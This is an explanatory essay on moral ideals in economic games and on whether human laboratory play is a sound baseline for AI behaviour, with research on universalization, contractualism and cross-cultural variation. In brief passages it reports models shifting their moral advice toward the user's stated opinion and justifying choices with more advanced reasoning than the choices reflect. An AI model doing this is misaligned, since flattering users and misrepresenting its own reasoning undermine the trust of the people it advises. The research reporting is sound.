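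Only κ = 1 is a moral ideal, since any smaller weight mixes in self-interest. In their 2012 working paper, Alger and Weibull derive the intermediate weights from evolution. People often deal with relatives, neighbors and others who share their values, so players of the same type meet more often than they would by chance. The weight that survives equals the strength of this tendency, and if players meet at random, selfishness survives. This may explain why people care what would happen if everyone did the same, but it doesn't show how much they ought to care.

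A harder problem is deciding what counts as doing the same thing. Suppose that one person with $10 and another with $100 are paying for a shared well. Each could ask what would happen if both gave $5, or if both gave 5% of their money. *Three Barriers to Kantian Cooperation under Inequality* (2026) analyzes two people with the same preferences but unequal starting wealth. There are several natural ways to universalize their contributions, and the two people can have directly opposed interests in which one is chosen. Universalization is thus most useful in symmetric games, where everyone has the same options and payoffs. *Kant-Q* (2026), a learning algorithm based on a similar idea, is only for symmetric games.

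### One prisoner's dilemma under four ideals

The prisoner's dilemma is symmetric, so all of these ideals apply to it easily. As before, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The table shows what a player should do when they know the other player's choice.

| Ideal | If the other cooperates | If the other defects |
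|---|---|---|
| Largest total | Cooperate (6 points against 5) | Cooperate (5 against 2) |
| Best outcome for the worst off | Cooperate (3 against 0) | Defect (1 against 0) |
| Inequality aversion | Cooperate if β is at least 0.4 | Defect |
| Universalization | Cooperate if κ is at least 1/2 | Cooperate if κ is at least 1/3 |

A player who maximizes the two players' combined score always cooperates, even with someone who never does. Over ten rounds, this player would earn nothing and the defector would earn 50 points, which is still more than the combined 20 points from mutual defection. Few people would call that fair, and it rewards the defector.

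The worst-off rule avoids this result only in its strict form. A milder version gives extra weight to low payoffs without ignoring the high ones, for example by adding the square roots of the payoffs. Cooperating with a defector then scores √5, or about 2.24, and defecting scores 2, so the player still cooperates.

An inequality-averse player values defecting against a cooperator at 5 − 5β, because the defector ends 5 points ahead, and values cooperating with a cooperator at 3. The player never cooperates with a defector, because doing so earns nothing and adds envy.

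Under universalization, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 3 points and defecting is worth 5(1 − κ) + κ, or 5 − 4κ, so cooperating is at least as good once κ reaches one half. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 3κ and defecting is worth 1, so κ only has to reach one third. A player whose κ is between one third and one half therefore cooperates with defectors and exploits cooperators, the reverse of what most people would consider fair. This happens because defecting gains 2 points against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector, while the imagined loss if everyone defected is 2 points in both cases.

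These thresholds assume that a player must either cooperate or defect. Alger and Weibull also let players randomize, in a game where every payoff is 2 points higher. When both players have the same κ, they cooperate some of the time once κ passes one quarter and always once it reaches two thirds. When κ is one half, each cooperates with a probability of two thirds. Even a precisely stated ideal can therefore imply different behavior depending on which choices the game allows.

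### Splitting money without knowing one's role

The ultimatum game isn't symmetric because the proposer and responder make different decisions. One way for a player to be impartial is to choose a division before learning which role they will have.

Suppose that the sum is $10, the responder will get *s* dollars, and each role is equally likely. If the responder accepts, the player can expect

½ × (10 − *s*) + ½ × *s* = 5 dollars.

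The *s* cancels out, so a risk-neutral player, who cares only about the average amount of money, is indifferent between an equal split and one that leaves the responder with a cent. Impartiality alone does not require equality, but it does count against rejection, which leaves both players with nothing.

Equality follows only with another premise, such as a dislike of risk. If the value of money is its square root, an equal split of $10 is worth about 2.24 (√5) to each person, while an even chance of $9 or $1 is worth 2 on average. Rawls asked people to choose principles behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own position in society, and argued that they should make the worst position as good as possible. Someone who reasons this way splits the $10 equally. Harsanyi used a similar veil to defend utilitarianism, so the veil alone doesn't imply Rawls's principle.

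The same premise matters to a universalizing dictator who might have been the recipient. If a dollar is always worth the same, this player gives nothing unless κ is 1, when every gift is equally good. If the value of money is instead its logarithm, so that each extra dollar is worth less than the last, the best gift *g* satisfies *g* = κ(10 − *g*). The player then gives $5 when κ is 1, and $2.80, the human average, when κ is about 0.39. On these assumptions, a partly selfish universalizer would give the average gift, and the ideal gift is half the money.

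### Principles that people could agree to

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon held that an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. This is a form of contractualism, the family of theories that base morality on agreement. A contractualist compares the objections of individuals instead of adding up gains as a utilitarian would.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator can reasonably reject a principle that lets the other player take 5 points and leave them with none. But it also seems reasonable to reject a duty to keep cooperating with a known defector. In the ultimatum game, a responder could object to a principle that gives proposers nine tenths of the money because a coin toss put them in that role. A proposer who had earned the money would have a better reply, so contractualists need to know where it came from, and the payoffs don't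 show that.

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, applied this way of thinking to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). Gabriel argued that developers need fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse, rather than the one true moral theory, and that human rights are one possible source of such principles.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also want to align AI with norms that people negotiate, rather than with everyone's combined preferences. One of their examples is a language model that could generate copyrighted stories. If most users said they would enjoy this, a simple vote would allow it. A contractualist might give copyright holders a veto, because the majority should not override their claim. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also see practical advantages. Self-interested companies are more likely to accept rules that benefit them all than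 to build an AI devoted to everyone's welfare, and an AI can learn a limited set of rules more easily than the preferences of billions of people.

People may not agree on which norms an AI should follow. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that an AI could follow norms people would agree to hypothetically, and that no agreement is necessary where one person's AI barely affects anyone else. But whoever works out the hypothetical agreement has to decide which objections are reasonable. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) makes that step explicit. Its method models a negotiation in which everyone affected by an action can give reasons for or against it, and then compares the strength of those reasons. The weights given to the reasons are open to inspection, but somebody still has to choose them. The method also judges one action at a time, so it can't yet handle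 a repeated game, where a defection may be a fair response to an earlier one.

### Standards that depend on the AI's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI should meet the standards of its role, rather than one ideal for every situation. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should do what a good assistant would do. They argue that developers already work this way without saying so. The people companies pay to compare a model's answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not which one they would like to receive.

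In their account, a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person wants, and it leaves hard personal choices to that person. It also respects other people's interests, and might refuse to help a user harm someone. Without that last condition, the proposal would excuse any conduct a role called for.

This helps to explain why the games are such an unclear guide to how an AI should behave. An AI that divides an inheritance among heirs, one that bargains for a buyer and one that allocates public housing might all face the same payoffs. Equal treatment is central to the first and last jobs, but the AI bargaining for a buyer has duties to that buyer and isn't expected to be impartial. Roles can also justify partiality that the impartial ideals exclude. Lu and colleagues asked their retrained versions of GPT-4o about self-driving cars that would sacrifice passengers to save more lives. The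 self-interested version was less willing to buy such a car when family members would be riding in it, while the universalizing version gave the same answer whoever was inside. Many people would think a parent is allowed to care whether their family is in the car.

Someone still has to decide what an AI's role requires. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which adopts the role-based view, concludes that developers should justify each model's standards and base them on fair deliberation among the people affected. Role-based standards therefore need support from something like contractualism, and may be better understood as a way of applying moral ideals than as a rival to them.

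### Evidence that people universalize

People may have more reason to accept universalization as a standard if they already use it in their own moral judgments. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) tested whether they do in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*. In their main story, 20 vacationers fish in a lake, and a new hook would let each of them catch more. Nothing bad happens if fewer than three people use the hook, but the fish die out if more than seven do. One vacationer, John, wants to use it and knows that nobody else will.

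John's use of the hook does no harm in either version of the story. When none of the others wanted to use it, 76% of participants found his choice acceptable. When all of them wanted to use it but held back to protect the fish, only 44% did. The difference suggests that about a third of participants were asking what would happen if everyone felt free to use the hook. The words "felt free" matter, because simply asking what would happen if everyone did the same would make it wrong to become a dentist.

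Participants might instead have inferred a local norm from the others' restraint. A second experiment tested this by keeping the restraint the same and removing the danger to the fish. Approval was 93% without the danger, compared with 51% with it.

Levine and colleagues also tried a version in which John runs a tour boat and a new motor oil threatens only the fishermen's catch. John would lose nothing if everyone used the oil, so a universalizer who considered only John's payoff would allow it. Participants still objected more when many people wanted the oil. They seem to consider everyone's welfare when they universalize. This differs from both Kant's test for self-defeating plans and the last term in Alger and Weibull's formula.

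Many people did not show this pattern. When participants judged the story repeatedly with different numbers of interested people, 55% always approved and 18% always disapproved. The remaining 27% changed their answers, mostly at the number that would endanger the fish. Levine and colleagues also excluded many people who failed questions about the story, including 394 of the 1,000 recruited for the first fishing experiment.

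For children aged 4 to 11, the story was about taking a rock from a path that other children use. They were more likely to approve when no one else wanted a rock, and the effect didn't vary detectably with age. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg had thought such reasoning usually required training in philosophy. But the effect was small. Of 180 children who heard both versions, 143 gave the same answer to each, 26 changed their answer in the expected direction and 11 in the opposite direction.

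*Contractualist Moral Cognition*, a 2025 review, treats universalization as a quick way to work out what everyone could agree to. Levine and colleagues have since proposed a contractualist account that combines several kinds of moral reasoning. A 2026 reply in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* argues that these kinds of reasoning may be less neatly ordered than the account implies. Either way, the experiments show that a standard based on universalization would be familiar to many of the people living under it, though they can't prove universalization correct.

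### Consistency in AI models

An AI meant to follow any of these ideals should at least give the same verdict on the same case. Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) tested four models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for this in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*. They simulated 48,000 conversations based on 200 dilemmas, each with one consideration for an action and one against. They did not test for universalization or grade verdicts as right or wrong.

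The models passed some of the tests. Remarks about the weather did not affect their judgments, and relevant new facts generally did. But reversing the order of the two considerations switched the recommendation in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model. The models tended to favor whichever consideration came last, but this tendency was significant only when the user raised them in separate messages. Three of the models also shifted toward the user's stated opinion, by up to 6.5% of the scale on average. Claude Opus 4.6 showed no significant shift.

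A model can hardly be described as following a principle if its advice depends on which half of the story came first. Such a reversal is not necessarily a failure of moral reasoning, though, since a person might reasonably take the last point in a conversation as a hint about what matters most to the speaker.

A model's explanations are also an unreliable guide to its principles. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) examined 13 models and found that some justified their choices with a more advanced stage of moral reasoning than the choices reflected. Games can help because researchers can compare a model's choices under different payoffs with what a particular ideal requires. But good results in games may not carry over to other decisions. *MoralReason* (2025) describes an earlier project that trained a model on utilitarian and duty-based rewards. The training carried over to new games, but these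 were too similar to the training games to show that the model had learned a general principle.

### Whether disagreement favors the human average

A defender of the human average can point out that even the experts' ideals conflict, and that different developers' models already follow different ones. The Decoder's article *Same prompt, different morals* describes a benchmark in which Claude Opus 4.7 complied with only 24% of requests that would break a duty-based principle. Grok 4.2 judged more by consequences and carried out requests that other models refused. The defender could argue that if nobody can say which model is right, perhaps all of them should behave like ordinary people.

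But disagreement among moral ideals is not by itself a reason to defer to average behavior, which in these games is often not a compromise between them. The average player in the dictator game gives away 28% of the money. Strict priority to the worst off requires giving more, and so does utilitarianism if an extra dollar is worth less to people who have more.

The ideals also agree more than the argument implies. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects against someone they know will cooperate lowers the total payoff, leaves the worst-off player with less, and does something that would hurt everyone if everyone did it. The victim could reasonably object, and a player who felt enough guilt would not do it. People nevertheless defect often, and many free-ride on others' contributions in public goods games, so a model that copied this conduct would fail by every ideal.

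Spite could also be excluded. Suppose that a player pays $1 to destroy $1.25 of someone else's money, and that this cannot change anyone's later behavior. Both players end up poorer, so the total falls and the worst-off player has less. If both did the same, each would lose $2.25. The victim could reasonably reject a principle that allowed it. Inequality aversion permits such an act only when the spiteful player has less than the victim, and only because the formula includes envy, the part with the weakest claim to be a moral ideal. All of these ideals rule out hurting someone who is no better off than oneself.

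Punishment is different because it may do some good later. Fehr and Schmidt note that groups can sustain cooperation when members can pay to punish free riders. But people can use the same sanctions to enforce bad norms. The Centre for Human Progress research project *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (2026), led by Sydney Levine and Michael Muthukrishna, will therefore judge the norms that groups of AI agents settle on by explicit standards of fairness, not by whether the norms last.

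Rejecting a low offer in the ultimatum game is a harder case. A single rejection destroys money and helps nobody, but a rule of rejecting low offers can lead to fairer ones if proposers know about it in advance, and it may never have to be carried out. The ideals leave room for disagreement about this and about how to treat a known defector. In such cases, local custom could reasonably decide between the acceptable options, particularly where people already rely on it. Human behavior would then be part of the standard, but the average would not be a target in games where every ideal counts against it.

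## What laboratory play by humans measures

The average gift in the dictator game, $2.80 out of $10, could show how much people care about strangers or how students react when a researcher hands them $10 and asks whether they want to share it. To separate the two explanations, economists have changed details of the games, such as where the money comes from or who can see the choice, and checked whether people still played the same way.

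### Letting dictators take money

In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, List (2007) ran four versions of the game with undergraduates at the University of Maryland. Both players received $5, and dictators received another $5. In the standard version, dictators could give away up to $5. The second version also let them take up to $1 from the recipient, and the third let them take up to $5. The fourth also allowed taking up to $5, but both players had first earned their money in a 30-minute task that included sorting mail for a charity.

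| Version | Dictators | Share who gave money | Average transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give only | 24 | 71% | $1.33 given |
| Give, or take up to $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 given |
| Give, or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | $2.48 taken |
| Give, or take up to $5, with earned money | 47 | 6% | $1.00 taken |

Inequality aversion can't account for these results. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a dictator who gives anything has a guilt weight above 0.5 and gives $2.50, which leaves both players with $7.50. Adding the option to take money wouldn't change that choice, so the share of givers should have stayed at 71%.

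List suggests that people read the choices they are given as a clue to what others expect of them. In the standard game, giving nothing is the most selfish thing a dictator can do. Once taking is allowed, someone can give nothing and still feel fairly decent. *Dictator game giving* (Bardsley, 2008) reports experiments that predate List's and also found that a chance to take money could lead people to take rather than give. In one version, dictators could give up to seven units or take up to two. Bardsley concluded that gifts in the standard game are probably an artifact of the experiment, though social norms specific to the situation may also play a part.

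Fewer people give in dictator games when they can also take from the recipient, and this effect has held up fairly well. Alexander Cappelen and colleagues found in 2013 that a taking option cut the share of givers from 74% to 34%. Abraham and Krčál (2026), in *Dictator Giving When Recipients Can Opt Out*, report a fall from 64% to 42% among Czech students, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some of their 288 participants were in pairs where the recipient chose whether to enter the game, as someone might choose whether to ask for help. In those pairs, the taking option cut the share of givers only from 50% to 43%.

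Abraham and Krčál conclude that the version with voluntary entry may be a steadier measure of altruism. Their evidence is weak, because the difference between the two declines was not statistically significant. The average transfer fell further with voluntary entry, from 42 units given to 8 taken once dictators could take, compared with 32 given to 6 taken with random entry. The share of dictators who made the most selfish choice available changed less. With random entry, it was 36% without the taking option and 32% with it, which suggests that the option mostly affected people who were neither completely selfish nor firmly committed to sharing.

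### Earned money

In *Hardnose the Dictator*, Cherry, Frykblom and Shogren (2002) had dictators divide money they had earned. When nobody else, not even the experimenter, could know what a dictator had done, 95% kept all of it. In an earlier experiment with similar anonymity, about 40% of dictators shared money they had not earned.

People's generosity may still have been real. Many people think that someone who worked for money has a stronger claim to it, and List's fourth version shows that they apply this view to others as well as to themselves. In that version, both players had worked for their money, and 66% of dictators neither gave nor took anything. Only 13 of 47 took money, though a purely selfish player would have taken the full $5.

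The 28% average therefore describes what people do with a windfall. Abraham and Krčál note that people outside the laboratory rarely, if ever, receive windfalls to share with somebody else. An AI that manages a family's savings handles earned money, and the average human gift of such money to an anonymous stranger could be close to zero.

### Being watched

Participants in most experiments are anonymous to each other but not to the experimenter. *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games* (Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues, 1991) introduced a procedure to hide each dictator's choice from everyone else. Fourteen dictators each received an unmarked envelope. Twelve of the envelopes each held ten $1 bills and ten blank slips of paper, and the other two each held twenty blank slips. Each dictator opened the envelope inside a large cardboard box, removed ten items in any mix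 of bills and slips, and returned the rest. Every envelope then felt equally thick, and a recipient who found only blank slips couldn't tell whether the dictator had kept all the money or had never had any.

Two thirds of the 36 dictators in these sessions gave nothing. Two gave half, and one gave $9. Hoffman and colleagues later enlarged the sample. *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World* (Levitt and List, 2007) reports that, in the published results, 12 of 77 dictators (16%) gave at least $3 under full anonymity, compared with 22 of 48 (46%) under ordinary conditions.

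Levitt and List also mention two studies that cast doubt on this result. They add an objection from the economist George Loewenstein that such elaborate secrecy may suggest to people that the experimenter expects them to behave badly. If so, the procedure replaces one kind of pressure with another.

A more natural way to remove the pressure is not to tell people they are in an experiment. Winking and Mizer (2013), in *Natural-field dictator game shows no altruistic giving*, gave people chips they could share with a second person, who was secretly working with the researchers. According to *Are All Dictator Game Results Artifacts*, a commentary on the study, none of the 60 people who were unaware of the experiment shared any chips. The commentary warns against concluding much from one study of one population. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people simply like to give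 strangers a quarter of any windfall.

A baseline from observed players is a poor guide to how people treat strangers when nobody will know. It still reflects real behavior, since people spend much of their lives among others who can see what they do.

### Higher stakes

Ultimatum experiments typically involve only about $10. Steffen Andersen and colleagues (2011) tried much larger sums in villages in northeast India, and Polachek and colleagues compared the villagers' results with those of language models. The 916 participants played for between 20 and 20,000 rupees, or roughly 1.6 to 1,600 hours of local wages. As the stakes rose, the villagers offered smaller shares and became less likely to reject low offers. Polachek and colleagues cite a warning by Larney and colleagues (2019) that the sample was too small to show whether this pattern is typical of people in general.

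Results from other experiments are mostly similar. Levitt and List describe an experiment in Slovakia, with stakes of up to eight days' wages, in which responders accepted unequal offers more often as the stakes rose. In a dictator game, raising the sum from $10 to $100 cut the median gift from 40% to 20% of the sum, but another study found no clear difference between $10 and $40. A study of trust and gift-exchange games found that fairness mattered at both low and high stakes.

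People can play differently at higher stakes without changing their values. A responder who would pay up to $5 to punish a stingy proposer rejects $2 out of $10 but accepts $20 out of $100. Fehr and Schmidt's formula can't account for this because every term in it grows in proportion to the stakes, so it predicts that the responder will reject the same percentage offers whether the total is $10 or $10,000. The 16% rejection rate therefore depends on the sums being small, and it would be a poor standard for an AI that negotiates the sale of a house.

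### Mistakes in the public goods game

People may contribute to a public good because they don't understand that keeping their points would earn them more. James Andreoni tested this in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments* (1995) by paying some players according to how their earnings ranked within the group. Since not everyone can rank first, contributing could no longer make the group as a whole better off, so he treated the remaining contributions as a sign of confusion. In the ordinary game, about three quarters of players cooperated on average. Andreoni estimated that about half of these cooperators were confused and the other half understood the game and chose to be kind.

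In 2002, Daniel Houser and Robert Kurzban had people play a public goods game with computers that followed a preset list of contributions. No other person could benefit, but the players still contributed about half as much as people in all-human groups.

A player who picked a contribution at random would give half on average, which is also the human baseline for the first round. But not all players choose at random. In a one-shot game reported in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez, 2015), 21% of players contributed nothing and another 21% contributed everything, far more than random choices would produce.

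If about half of contributions come from confusion, only about 25 of the 50 percentage points in the first-round baseline reflect deliberate cooperation. A model that understands the payoffs and contributes 50% would then match the human mean but deliberately cooperate about twice as much as people do. Confusion that fades with practice might also explain some of the decline in later rounds, but it doesn't explain why cooperation recovers after a restart.

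### Stable values and changing norms

All of these effects except confusion are compatible with stable values if people care about following norms and norms differ between situations. Niszczota and Antoniou cite evidence for this from Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber, who found that changes in norms changed people's behavior while their willingness to comply stayed the same.

The simple model of norm-following from the dictator game shows how this could produce List's results. When the norm is to give half, a dictator with γ = 2 gives 25%, which falls short of the norm by a quarter of the sum. If the option to take money changes the norm to neither giving nor taking, the same dictator again falls short by a quarter of the sum, and so takes 25%.

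Abraham and Krčál found some evidence of such a shift. They asked dictators how much they thought recipients expected from them. When a random device decided who entered, the average answer was a gain of about 25 units in the game without taking and a loss of about 17 in the game with taking.

This explanation would explain nothing if researchers could invent a norm to fit any result. Krupka and Weber's method prevents this by having people rate the possible choices separately from the game. If the explanation is right, the willingness to follow norms is the more stable human trait, and the 28% average reflects both that trait and the norm for one unusual situation.

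### From the laboratory to daily life

Levitt and List use a similar idea to argue that results from games may not carry over to other settings. In their model, a person's utility from an action *a* is

*M*(*a*, *v*, *n*, *s*) + *W*(*a*, *v*),

where *W* is the value of the money and *M* is the moral cost or benefit. The stakes *v* affect both, while the strength of the social norm *n* and the degree of scrutiny *s* affect only the moral part. Experiments typically combine close scrutiny with small stakes, so Levitt and List expect people to behave better there than in many markets.

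In the laboratory part of List's 2006 study, sports-card dealers provided better cards to buyers who offered more money, as they would if they cared about fairness. List then sent buyers to a card show, where the dealers didn't know about the experiment. When buyers couldn't have a card's quality checked or were unlikely to return, higher offers got them hardly any better cards. Dealers reliably gave better cards for higher offers only when their reputation was at stake.

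A British fruit farm paid workers according to how fast they picked compared with others, so each person's hard work lowered everyone else's pay. The workers took this into account only when they could see one another work. In another study, people who had never donated to certain charities gave them 60% of their money in a laboratory experiment.

People may also bring habits from daily life into the laboratory. Even when told that a game will not be repeated, people who usually deal with the same neighbors and colleagues may act as if their reputation mattered. Levitt and List cite a review of 15 studies that compared groups with changing members to groups that stayed together. Contributions were higher in the changing groups in five studies, higher in the fixed groups in six, and no different in the other four.

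Levitt and List also suspected that people who volunteer for experiments are unusually cooperative. *Do lab experiments misrepresent social preferences* found no sign of this, as students who were more generous in an unrelated donation were no more likely to take part in experiments. In a trust game, members of the general public returned significantly more than students did, so student averages may understate how trustworthy people are. If the average serves as a minimum standard for AI, one based on students could be too low.

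In a 2011 reply, the economist Colin Camerer argued that most experiments are meant to test general theories, not to imitate a particular market or workplace. Employers and customers also watch what people do, so scrutiny isn't unique to laboratories. Camerer reviewed studies that closely matched a laboratory task to a field setting and found no replicated case in which the results failed to carry over. Levitt and List had already accepted that a test of a general theory need not resemble daily life.

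Camerer's defense supports comparisons within an experiment more strongly than it supports averages. The finding that proposers offer more when responders can reject may well hold in other settings, even if the 40% average offer doesn't. A human baseline depends on the exact average, the kind of result most likely to change with the sum at stake, the source of the money and the audience.

Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez tested whether people who are generous in games are also generous elsewhere. They recruited 363 people in London for three sessions in one week. Participants described their past good deeds in the first session and played seven games in the second, including versions of the dictator, ultimatum, trust and public goods games. As participants left the third session with £30 in cash, a research assistant asked each of them for one favor: help with two boxes, the use of a phone, or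 a donation to a children's charity, an environmental charity or the laboratory itself.

Only one of the 48 correlations between play and behavior outside the laboratory was statistically significant, fewer than the two or three expected by chance. Three of the eight game decisions were correlated with reports of past good deeds, but none of those correlations exceeded 0.2. Participants were quite consistent from one game to another, however, with 32 of 48 correlations between game decisions significant, so the games seem to measure something stable about how a person plays games.

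This doesn't prove that games have no connection to daily life. Between 44 and 73 people faced each request, and with 50 people a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be statistically significant. Also, 88% of those asked to help with the boxes agreed, which left little variation to predict. Of 26 earlier studies that Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez classify, 7 found that games predicted some behavior in the field, 14 had mixed results and 5 found no relationship. They suspect that this record looks better than it should because journals prefer positive findings. The journal version of their paper, *On the external validity of social preference games* (2019), also concludes that the games explain social behavior in the field poorly.

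Researchers still disagree about whether play in laboratory games predicts everyday behavior. Al-Ubaydli and List, in *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics*, argue that strong conclusions require more field experiments that connect laboratory tasks to everyday settings. Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025), in *Searching for the External Validity of Social Preference Games*, point out that it is still unclear in which everyday settings the games should predict behavior, and asked experts for their views. Until that question is answered, a model's humanlike score in a game is weak evidence that it will act like a person at work.

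### Giving people and models the same instructions

A defender of the baseline can reply that it doesn't have to predict daily life. If people and models read the same instructions, any oddity in the game should affect both, so their play can still be compared, just as a badly calibrated scale still shows which of two parcels is heavier.

Comparing a model's offers with people's shows which is more generous only if the other influences on those offers affect both equally. Identical instructions help, because models can be sensitive to small changes in wording, but they don't make the situations identical. A human dictator can keep real money, may worry about looking greedy and sometimes misunderstands the rules. A model has no use for the money. In Polachek and colleagues' comparison, the villagers could win 1,600 hours' wages, whereas the models were given only the number 20,000. Andersen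 and colleagues had also worded the instructions to encourage low offers, so that responders would have enough of them to reject. If a model offers more than the villagers did, it may be more generous, or it may have responded less to that encouragement.

Even so, the defense holds when the purpose is to describe a model. A researcher can report how people and a model responded to the same text, as long as the report specifies the version of the game. A model that never transfers any money gives $1.33 less than the human mean in List's standard game, but it leaves recipients $2.48 better off than people do on average in the version that allows taking up to $5.

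When an AI stands in for people, the defense works only if the goal is to predict other experiments. List's students gave much less often when they could also take money, so an AI standing in for them should do the same, whether or not their gifts expressed real altruism. A company that wants to forecast how customers will haggle needs evidence from customers, which it can't get by matching the instructions of a laboratory game.

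The defense also doesn't justify using the average as a minimum or a target. Suppose a developer requires a model to treat others at least as well as people do in the same game. In List's version with earned money, dictators took $1.00 on average, so a model that took $1.00 from every recipient would pass. But two thirds of the dictators took nothing, so if the developer used the most common choice instead, the model would have to take nothing. To choose between these minimums, the developer has to decide whether it is acceptable to take money that someone else earned, and identical instructions can't settle that.

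## How much human play varies between societies

People in different societies play the same game differently, even with the same rules and comparable stakes. Most published averages come from students in a few rich countries, so comparing an AI with "human" play usually means comparing it with a small part of humanity. How much this matters depends on how differently people elsewhere play.

### Fifteen small-scale societies

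Early comparisons between countries used university students, and those in Pittsburgh, Jerusalem, Tokyo and Yogyakarta played the ultimatum game in much the same way. In 1996, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich ran the game with the Machiguenga, who farm small forest clearings in the Peruvian Amazon. The Machiguenga offered 26% on average, compared with 40% to 45% among students, and rejected almost no offers.

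To find out whether the Machiguenga were an exception, twelve field researchers took the game to other remote places. *“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) reports the results from 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and small farmers. People in 564 pairs played once, without knowing who their partner was, for at least a day's local wages. Seven of the societies show the range of play.

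| Society | Average offer | Offers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Lamalera, Indonesia | 57% | Not comparable |
| Aché, Paraguay | 48% | 0 of 51 |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | 43% | 8 of 30 |
| Tsimane, Bolivia | 37% | 0 of 70 |
| Hadza, Tanzania | 33% | 13 of 55 |
| Machiguenga, Peru | 26% | 1 of 21 |
| Quichua, Ecuador | 25% | 0 of 14 |

Responses to low offers varied between societies. Nearly half of the Tsimane responders were offered 30% or less, and all of them accepted. The Hadza rejected 43% of offers of 20% or less. The Au and the Gnau, another people of Papua New Guinea, rejected offers of more than half about as often as offers of less than half. In Lamalera, the researcher gave responders invented low offers to see whether they would refuse them, so the rejections there aren't evidence about the real offers.

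People did not play as pure self-interest predicts in any of the 15 societies. To check whether proposers in the ultimatum game were just being careful, Henrich and colleagues worked out which offer would have earned the most given the rejections in each society. The average offer was higher than this wherever they could calculate it, though in about half of the cases the gap could have been due to chance. Proposers who were very unsure what others would refuse might still have offered that much out of caution. But caution can't explain giving in the dictator game, where recipients can't refuse. The Orma of Kenya gave 31%, the Tsimane 32% and the Hadza 20%. Few or none of them gave nothing, which is the most common choice among students.

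In the public goods game, too, groups with similar average contributions can play differently. Students playing a single round contribute 40% to 60% of their endowment on average, and most of them contribute either everything or nothing. The Tsimane contributed 54% on average, but only 1.5% of them contributed everything and 5% contributed nothing.

### Markets, whales and unwanted gifts

Henrich and colleagues had expected play to reflect how people make a living. They ranked the societies by how much daily work depends on cooperation outside the immediate family, and by how integrated people are into markets. The market ranking also took settlement size and political organization into account. Together the two rankings accounted for 47% of the variation in average offers between societies. A person's sex, age, wealth and schooling predicted very little about how they played.

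In some societies, play resembled daily life. When a whaling crew in Lamalera brings in a large catch, a designated person carefully divides it among the crew, the sailmaker and others in the community. Most Lamalera proposers offered exactly half, and most of the rest offered more. The Orma recognized the public goods game at once as a *harambee*, a village collection for a school or a road, and contributed 58%. Among the Au, accepting a gift creates a debt that the giver may call in at an inconvenient time, which may be why people refuse offers that look generous to an outsider.

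Such a parallel is easy to find once the result is known. The Aché and the Hadza both hunt and share meat, so someone might have predicted similar offers. The explanation for the difference is how they share. Aché hunters often leave their catch outside the camp for others to find, while Hadza hunters sometimes wait until dark to sneak meat home.

The rankings also don't establish the direction of cause and effect. People may learn to treat strangers fairly by trading in markets, or people who already do so may find it easier to trade. Within a society, people with more exposure to markets generally didn't offer more. Offers varied between Tsimane villages, but not with distance from the market town.

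The experiments also differed in method. The Lamalera players divided packs of cigarettes, to avoid the appearance of gambling, and the researcher working with the Aché explained the game by comparing it to sharing the meat of a hunted animal. Henrich and colleagues accept that differences between experimenters may explain some of the variation, but they reply that societies still differed when the researcher and script were the same. Using one script, Henrich recorded average offers of 26% from the Machiguenga, 34% from the Mapuche of Chile and 48% from students in Los Angeles. Several samples were also very small, including two of ten pairs.

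A second round of experiments dealt with some of these problems. Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues (2010), in *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, used a standard script to test 2,148 people in 15 populations, ten of them new. They measured market integration by the share of calories a household bought, rather than by the researchers' ranking. Average dictator gifts ranged from 26% to 47%, and market integration accounted for about half of the variation between populations. Two populations in New Guinea remained exceptions, because they gave a lot but bought little of their food.

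The evidence on religion is weaker. Christians and Muslims offered 6 to 10 percentage points more in the dictator and ultimatum games than people who followed a local religion or none. That difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for continent. Only about a tenth of the participants belonged to neither world religion, and they were concentrated in a few places.

Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues conclude that games played in industrialized countries measure a combination of human nature and norms that have developed for dealing with strangers, especially in markets. If so, the usual human baseline partly reflects people's lifelong experience of buying and selling.

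### Punishing the stingy and the generous

Societies differ even more in how willing people are to punish. In *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* (2006), Henrich, McElreath and colleagues had 1,762 adults play the ultimatum game and a version of the dictator game with an observer. The observer received half as much money as the dictator had to divide, and could spend a fifth of that money to make the dictator lose three times what the observer spent. When a dictator gave nothing, about 28% of Tsimane and Hadza observers were willing to pay to punish, compared with over 90% among the Gusii and Maragoli of Kenya.

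In five societies, under 15% of people were willing to reject a 10% offer in the ultimatum game, while in four others over 60% were. But in every population, people became less likely to reject an offer as it rose from nothing to half. Above half, rejections increased again in six of the 14 non-student populations. The Au, the Hadza and the Tsimane, whose play had looked unusual in the earlier study, played much as they had before.

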